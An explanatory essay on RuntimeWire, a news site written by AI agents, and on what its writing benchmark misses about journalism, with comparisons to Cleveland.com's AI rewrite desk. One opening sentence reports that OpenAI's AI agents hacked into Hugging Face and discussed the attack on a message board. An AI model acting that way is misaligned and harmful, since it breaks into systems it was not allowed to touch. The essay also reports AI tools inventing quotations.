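RuntimeWire's best-known article came from Black Hat, a computer security conference in Las Vegas, in early August 2026. OpenAI gave a surprise talk there about how its AI agents had hacked into the model-hosting site Hugging Face, and revealed that the agents had discussed the attack on a message board.

Merket wasn't at the talk. He told Gizmodo that he saw a photo on X from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that included a QR code for the talk's live captions. He captured a transcript and gave it to his agents, which researched, drafted, edited and fact-checked the story. By Merket's account, it appeared about six minutes later. *When an AI news site breaks a story* (Roush, 2026) quotes Kate Knibbs of WIRED, who wrote that RuntimeWire had beaten her magazine by more than three hours, although WIRED was one of the quickest to cover the talk.

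The agents' part of this job was unusually close to an Editorial Craft task, because a person had recognised the news and found the source, and the agents had to turn the supplied material into a story. The source was also good, since OpenAI was describing its own incident. But unlike the benchmark's clean prompts, a transcript of live captions can contain misheard names and numbers.

GLM-5.3-Flash could have worked at roughly this speed. The Black Hat article was about 1,500 words, or 2,000 tokens. With 5,000 reasoning tokens, one draft would take about 2 minutes 23 seconds on Z.ai's own service. A draft and one complete rewrite would fit into six minutes, with little time left for research. RuntimeWire could have spent another half hour on checks and still published more than two and a half hours before WIRED.

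Readers disagreed about the writing. Ingram, a veteran technology journalist, found the article clear, comprehensive and better than many technology stories written by people. It contained useful facts he had not seen elsewhere, and he could not have told that AI wrote it. Gizmodo called the tone "rather flat and mechanical" and said the writing lacked the insight and investigative depth of a good human reporter. Salkever liked the site's plain language and visible sourcing but called its output "high-quality slop". According to Ingram, WIRED quoted Nicholas Diakopoulos, who runs a computational journalism lab at Northwestern University, as being unsure that AI-written news sites would find much of an audience.

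These opinions conflict less than they seem to. Ingram mostly praised clarity and completeness, which a model can achieve with a good transcript. Gizmodo wanted context and interpretation, which often depend on years of covering a subject or on sources who will explain what a company left out. A test that supplies the facts reveals little about whether a model can provide that context and interpretation. All three writers also knew AI had produced the article, so a blind comparison with WIRED's version would have been better evidence about the prose.

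### What the tasks leave out

Every Editorial Craft prompt supplies invented facts, which the model is allowed to treat as true. This is a sensible way to test writing, because all the models start with the same material and none can benefit from having read about the event. But it doesn't test whether a model can check that the facts are right, which a reporter has to do first.

The Mill's *The fake journalist and AI writing our news* describes a case in which the material itself was false. Jacob Furedi, editor of the newsletter Dispatch, received a pitch about Gravemont, supposedly a former mining town in Colorado that had become a secret training ground for death investigators. The story appealed to him, but something seemed wrong, so he looked for more details. The pitch came from "Margaux Blanchard", a fake journalist whose byline also appeared in WIRED. If the same pitch were an Editorial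 Craft prompt, a model would be right to accept that Gravemont existed and write an attractive headline, but in a newsroom a better headline would only make the false story more convincing.

Sources that contradict each other create a similar problem. A company might announce that it has raised $50 million while its official filing shows $35 million. The two figures may cover different dates, or the announcement may include money that investors have only promised. Someone has to read the filing and probably call the company to find out which is right, because better phrasing can't settle it.

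A language model can send an email, but it has no relationship with the recipient. Merket acknowledges this in the remark about fifteen phone calls. Some people also give reporters information only on certain conditions, such as that their names stay out of the story, and an editor has to decide whether to accept those conditions and how to protect the source.

The benchmark also omits legal risk, since an invented company in a prompt can't sue. RuntimeWire has covered a lawsuit in which X accuses a former manager of taking $12,000 in cryptocurrency and bribing employees to restore scam accounts. It has also covered an engineer who says Apple fired him for refusing to send customers' device IDs to AT&T. An editor who cuts "accuses" or "says" from such stories for brevity turns an allegation into a statement of fact, which the other side may sue over.

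The tasks also leave out long documents, although journalists already use AI heavily for them. *New York Times folds newsroom AI agents into one tool* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that more than 100 *New York Times* journalists asked the newspaper's Epstein Files Engine about 4,500 questions between 9 February and mid-June. The newspaper has since combined its document tools with archive search and checks against its stylebook. A model used for such work has to find the right page among thousands and avoid inventing one. A test with short prompts can't show how reliably GLM-5.3-Flash would do that.

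RuntimeWire does work that its benchmark doesn't cover. Salkever describes the site's report on Project Parka, an unannounced meeting recorder that the site found in the code of Anthropic's Claude desktop app. RuntimeWire tried to switch the feature on, failed, and reported that Anthropic might never release it. It also published digital fingerprints of the files so others could check that they had the same version. The site labels the story as Merket's original reporting and doesn't disclose how much of the investigation was done by agents. In a story like this, careful testing and an honest account of a failed attempt matter more than the quality of the opening sentence.

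### Errors in published work

RuntimeWire's article about its October ranking includes Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic makes, in a group of "OpenAI models." The sentence is grammatical and reads smoothly, but it will mislead readers who don't know the companies. Good prose doesn't prevent small factual errors like this one, which a check of each model against a list of makers would have caught.

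Even a low error rate adds up at RuntimeWire's volume. Suppose an article makes 30 factual claims and each has a 99 percent chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole article is correct is:

0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74

About a quarter of the articles, or five to six of the 21 the site publishes each day, would then contain at least one error. If Merket makes the final decision on six in ten regardless of their quality, about two of the faulty articles would go out each day without his approval. The 99 percent is an assumption, and RuntimeWire's real rate could be better or worse. Counting the errors in a random sample of its articles would provide much stronger evidence about the system than a writing score.

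Cleveland.com, the website associated with Ohio's *Plain Dealer* newspaper, gives AI a narrower job. CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) describes the site's AI rewrite desk, which began work in January. Reporters send their notes to Joshua Newman, the desk's specialist. He uses an in-house version of ChatGPT to turn them into an article, which he and the reporter both check. This arrangement makes better use of what Editorial Craft measures, because the model starts with facts that a reporter has gathered.

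The desk still finds invented material, most often in quotations, even though the model only has to copy them from the notes. Leila Atassi, the editor in charge, told CJR that no such errors had reached publication. She also said the journalists wrote as many stories per week as before and gained an extra day for reporting in the field. One of them, Hannah Drown, used the time to talk to families at their kitchen tables in rural Lorain County about a proposed land deal. Atassi runs the project and made these claims after only a few weeks, but the benefit she describes is plausible.

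An earlier experiment at Cleveland.com had the opposite effect. Its AI tools searched for story ideas and helped with first drafts, and they found so many stories that reporters spent more time typing than ever. After Chris Quinn, the site's editor, praised the new desk in a letter to readers, a *HuffPost* editor argued that anyone who wanted to remove writing from reporters' work should resign. Gina Chua, who studies AI and journalism at the City University of New York, was more favourable, telling CJR that AI is better at editing than writing but can handle simple stories, particularly if a person reads them before publication.

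Assurances from a tool's owner can't replace that reading. The newspaper company McClatchy told its journalists that its AI writing tool "does not add, change, or invent facts". CJR responded with a critical item, *Erroneous AI* (2026), in its column of praise and criticism for journalism.

RuntimeWire could add some of this work to its benchmark at little expense. A prompt could include a quotation that differs from the attached transcript, two figures that can't both be right, or an accusation with no source. The model would have to report the problem before writing, and a fixed rule could score whether it found the problem. Such tasks wouldn't show whether a model can persuade a reluctant official to talk, but a model that wrote a polished story from bad material would lose points.
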